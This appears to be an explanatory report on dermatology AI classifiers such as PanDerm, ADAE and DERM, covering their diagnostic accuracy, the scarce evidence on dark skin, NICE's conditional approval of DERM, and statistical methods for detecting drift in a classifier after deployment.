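On the simpler question of benign or malignant, PanDerm looked better than the physicians. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians, with specificities of 94% and 65%. PanDerm's balanced accuracy and specificity imply a sensitivity of only about 70%, so it missed roughly three cancers in ten, more than the most experienced physicians did. Its AUC of 0.91 suggests that a lower threshold would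 catch many of the missed cancers but raise more false alarms.

Adding patient details and an ordinary photograph lowered PanDerm's accuracy by six points, though they help human readers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers think this happened because the model had learned from close-up photographs and was tested on more distant ones. Distance from the skin is a nuisance factor in the sense used here. The cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed seemed to be mostly on the hands and feet, perhaps because public training sets contain few melanomas from those sites.

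All of this testing used images, and the physicians never met the patients. Although this reader study is harder and more varied, it can't replace a prospective one.

### Dark skin

Neither test of ADAE shows how well it works on dark skin. Doctors usually record skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very light) to VI (very dark). The German test set contained only five lesions on skin of type V or VI, one of them a melanoma, and PROVE-AI had no participants of either type. Evidence for type IV is also limited. ADAE flagged all nine type IV melanomas in Germany, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 66%.

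A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points either way, researchers need about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

melanomas. At the German study's rate of one melanoma on type V or VI skin per 1,571 suspicious lesions, they would have to collect more than 200,000 lesions. Researchers can get there only by recruiting in places where more patients have dark skin, or by pooling cases from many hospitals.

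Public image sets don't fill the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,168 images of the two darkest skin types (V and VI) in Fitzpatrick-17k, which has only 573 melanomas across all skin types. SCIN, a newer set that Google and Stanford researchers collected from internet users, has more than 10,000 images, about 6% of which show type V or VI skin. Cancers and precancers make up 1.35% of its conditions. If these were spread evenly across skin types, SCIN would contain about eight cancers or precancers on type V or VI skin, and few would be melanomas.

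None of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited did well on the Diverse Dermatology Images set. Results from outside Europe and North America are also discouraging. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a study of a consumer app, Aysa, in a semi-urban part of India. The app's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 86.1% of cases across 12 groups of skin disease, but its sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%.

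### Products in use and their conditions

Some classifiers are already part of routine care. The most closely examined is DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. It analyses dermoscopic images of lesions that a general practitioner has referred as possible cancer, and returns a suspected diagnosis and a recommendation, such as discharge or urgent referral. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed DERM in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use.

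A review found that DERM caught 96.1% of malignant lesions at a specificity of 65.4%. If it worked on its own, about half of patients would go home without seeing a dermatologist, and around 1% of people would be sent home with a cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads. All the studies excluded a substantial share of participants, which could bias these figures in DERM's favour. Evidence on darker skin was largely missing. The same review pooled two studies of Moleanalyzer Pro, which caught 84.4% of melanomas at a specificity of 84.5%. It cleared more harmless lesions than dermatologists did but missed more melanomas.

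Skin Analytics has since published a much larger study. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients at 31 services in Britain and elsewhere between December 2023 and November 2025.

The classifier's sensitivity was between 94.6% and 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion, and 99.9% of the lesions it cleared were not melanomas. But only 2.1% of the lesions with a known outcome were melanomas, so a tool that cleared lesions at random would already be right about 98% of the time.

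The poster also shows how much specificity depends on the lesions. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged harmless by eye, but only 23.7% of those confirmed harmless by biopsy. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, fewer than the number of patients, so at least 34,000 patients had no lesion assessed by it. Of the assessed lesions, 22.5% had no confirmed outcome. All the authors work for the manufacturer.

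NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (May 2025) allowed the NHS to use DERM within teledermatology services, where specialists assess photographs remotely. The permission lasts three years while the company gathers more evidence, and NICE can withdraw it if the evidence doesn't come. The conditions include a national governance framework and a review by a healthcare professional. NICE also wants to know how accurate DERM is compared with teledermatology alone, particularly in people with black or brown skin.

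Skin Analytics describes a narrower role for human reviewers. Its page *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* mentions a dermatologist's review for patients with skin types V and VI, and *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make decisions about skin cancer without oversight. Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance to such unsupervised use, especially among clinicians.

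None of these products gives doctors a factor they can check against the lesion. DERM returns a diagnosis and a recommendation, Moleanalyzer Pro returns a number, and SkinVision returns a risk level. Heinlein and colleagues say that European transparency standards require explainability and that doctors and patients want it, and they list ADAE's lack of it as one of the main obstacles to its clinical use. NICE's conditions focus on accuracy, governance and human review, which a manufacturer could satisfy with an opaque classifier.

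### Watching a classifier after approval

A classifier that passes its trials can still get worse when a clinic buys a new camera, changes its lamps or starts to see different patients. A service can detect this by continuing to measure sensitivity, but that takes a long time because each service confirms few melanomas. It needs about 52 confirmed melanomas to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 80%. The services in the Skin Analytics poster averaged about 61 each over two years, so an average one would need about 20 months to collect enough cases.

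Autonomous use makes this harder still, because if a classifier clears a lesion and nobody else looks at it, a missed melanoma is discovered only when the patient returns. Skin Analytics avoided the problem in its data by having a dermatologist review every lesion, but that gives up the time autonomous use is meant to save. Reviewing a random sample takes less time but is not very informative. If 0.1% of cleared lesions are melanomas, a dermatologist who rechecks 1,000 of them should expect to find one melanoma.

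Interpretable nuisance factors could give an earlier warning because they need no diagnoses. A hospital could do the following:

1. During validation, run the encoder on every image and record the average and spread of each factor, such as brightness, tint, hair and magnification.
2. Each week, calculate the same averages for the new images. With a spread of 1 and 100 images a week, the weekly average has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of more than 0.3 is unlikely to be chance.
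3. When a factor shifts, look at that week's images and find the cause.
4. Multiply the shift by the factor's weight in the classifier to see whether it matters.

A readable classifier has a real advantage in the last step. In the invented formula σ(−3 + 2d + h), d is darkness and h is hair. If a failing lamp raises d by 0.4 for every lesion, the sum inside the brackets rises by 0.8. A lesion that used to score 0.27 now scores 0.45, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.3 would start flagging it. The same shift in a factor with a weight near zero would need no action. An ordinary network has no such weight, but a technician could estimate the effect by darkening old images and rescoring them, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the pink tint.

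One of the German hospitals shows what such a warning might look like. ADAE's AUC there was 0.775, compared with 0.921 at the other hospitals combined, and it cleared only 9 of 27 harmless lesions. Seven of the hospital's 66 lesions had no pigment, while the rate elsewhere would predict one or two. The probability of seven or more by chance is well under one in a thousand, so a working pigment factor would have raised an alarm before any pathology report came back. But the alarm would not have been enough to decide what to do. The hospital's patients were older, their lesions were larger, and its dermatologists also cleared fewer harmless lesions than their colleagues elsewhere, so the cases were probably harder, which adjusting a camera would not fix.

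Changes in the factors can also be misleading. A shift in brightness could mean a dimmer lamp or more patients with dark skin, which need different responses. The encoder may also fail on images from a new camera, so that its factors drift even though the lighting stays the same. With 32 factors checked weekly at the limits given above, chance alone would cause four or five false alarms a year.

Simpler monitors could track the average colour of the images, a measure of blur or the weekly share of lesions flagged. A fair test would replay the German images in weekly batches, with one camera set-up as the baseline, and compare how soon each monitor reacted and whether its alarms coincided with a real loss of accuracy. Many alarms might not, because ADAE's AUC was between 0.903 and 0.943 on the three camera set-ups in the test set, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.068). A monitor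 that reacted to every change of camera would mostly have raised alarms while the classifier was still working.
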